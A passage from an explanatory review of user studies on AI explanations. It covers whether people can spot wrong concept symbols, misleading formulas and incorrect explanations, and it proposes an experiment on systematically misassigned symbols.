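This study didn't show participants any wrong symbols, because they identified the concepts themselves in place of the concept extractor. If people overlook more than a quarter of the concepts on a list of eight, they will also overlook many errors in such a list. At the pace in the last row, checking all 112 symbols of the standard bird classifier would take more than two and a half minutes per photograph. Most participants said they preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 percent chose 64, the longest option.

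Recognizing the concepts did not help people much to predict the system's answer either. They chose correctly among four options about 64 percent of the time, however long the list of concepts was. People who saw example images were right 60 percent of the time and needed only 12 seconds per picture.

### A readable formula can distract from the input

People might do better if they can also see the formula behind the decision. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a computer model. Some participants saw the model's formula, a weighted sum of two or eight facts about the apartment, and others saw only its inputs and predicted price. The two-fact and eight-fact versions gave nearly the same predictions for the apartments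 in the experiments.

People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but seeing a formula made them worse at catching a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who didn't.

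Attention seems to explain why people who saw the formula were worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, some participants saw a note about the unusual combination of rooms, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

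The inputs in these experiments were true facts, so only the formula could be wrong. A person reading learned symbols has to check both the symbols and the reasoning. A panel of colored boxes may distract them from the picture in the same way. Asking people to judge the input before they see the symbols might help, but the sparrow and email studies did not test this.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

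In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) deliberately paired correct bird identifications with wrong written explanations. A workshop paper on the same work, *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, includes an example in which the system correctly identifies a cerulean warbler but wrongly describes it as having a white belly and a gray head. Wrong explanations made participants less accurate, especially those who knew little about birds.

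In a similar study, *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), 160 people classified architectural styles. Wrong explanations hurt their performance even when the advice was correct, and afterwards they also did worse without the system, apparently because they had learned from the false reasons. This is especially worrying when a system uses reasoning shortcuts, because a student learning from it would see correct answers throughout and have little reason to doubt the symbols.

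In both studies, people could in principle check the explanation against the picture. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They showed 200 people artificial curves that a simulated AI sorted into class A or class B, with the part of the curve that supposedly mattered highlighted. The highlighting overlapped with the part that really mattered by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the group. Participants learned the AI's answer in each of 20 practice rounds, then had to predict it for 20 new curves.

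People predicted the AI less well when the highlighting was 70 or 55 percent correct than when it was fully correct, with no further drop between 70 and 55. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the highlighting was fully correct, so those with faulty explanations couldn't tell how well they understood the AI. Some participants predicted the AI well but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what it used, much like a network with a reasoning shortcut, which gets right answers for the wrong reason.

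### Has anyone tested a systematic misassignment?

| Task | What was wrong | Could participants check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emails | Some symbols and decisions | Partly, because the names were vague |
| Sparrows | Some symbols and decisions | Yes, in the photograph |
| Skin images | Some symbols and decisions | Yes, as specialists |
| Blackjack | Symbols affected by aces and sevens | Yes, on the cards |
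| Scenes with lists of concepts | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Apartment prices | The formula, for unusual apartments | Yes, in the listed facts |
| Bird species and architecture | The written explanation | Yes, but less easily for novices |
| Artificial curves | The highlighted region | No |

None of these experiments was designed to test a symbol that consistently stands for the wrong thing but looks right on ordinary inputs. The blackjack study came close because its errors had a common cause, but people could see those errors by looking at the cards. The study with artificial curves used inputs that people couldn't judge, but it had no named symbols.

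In the earlier example with 100 pictures of junctions, a swap of "pedestrian" and "red light" was visible in only 10. Someone who views ten of these pictures at random has about a 26 percent chance of getting more than one that shows the swap. Even then, they might overlook the errors, as people did with many of the wrong sparrow symbols, or take each for an isolated mistake. To discover the swap, they would have to remember the errors and see what they have in common.

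People can't notice that the symbols are wrong if they can't judge the input. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are most likely to help when the decision is hard but the symbols are easy to check. For almost any patient, a decision about a knee x-ray is hard, but the symbols are hard to check too. Even with example pictures for each symbol, the patient couldn't judge whether the x-ray matches them.

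To test the missing case, researchers could train a sparrow system whose "white throat" symbol responds to a pale belly, and first show participants birds that have both features or neither. They could then add a few birds with only one feature and see whether participants begin to distrust the symbol. They should also ask what participants think the symbol responds to, because the people who predicted the AI's answers but described the wrong pattern would have passed a test that measured only their predictions.
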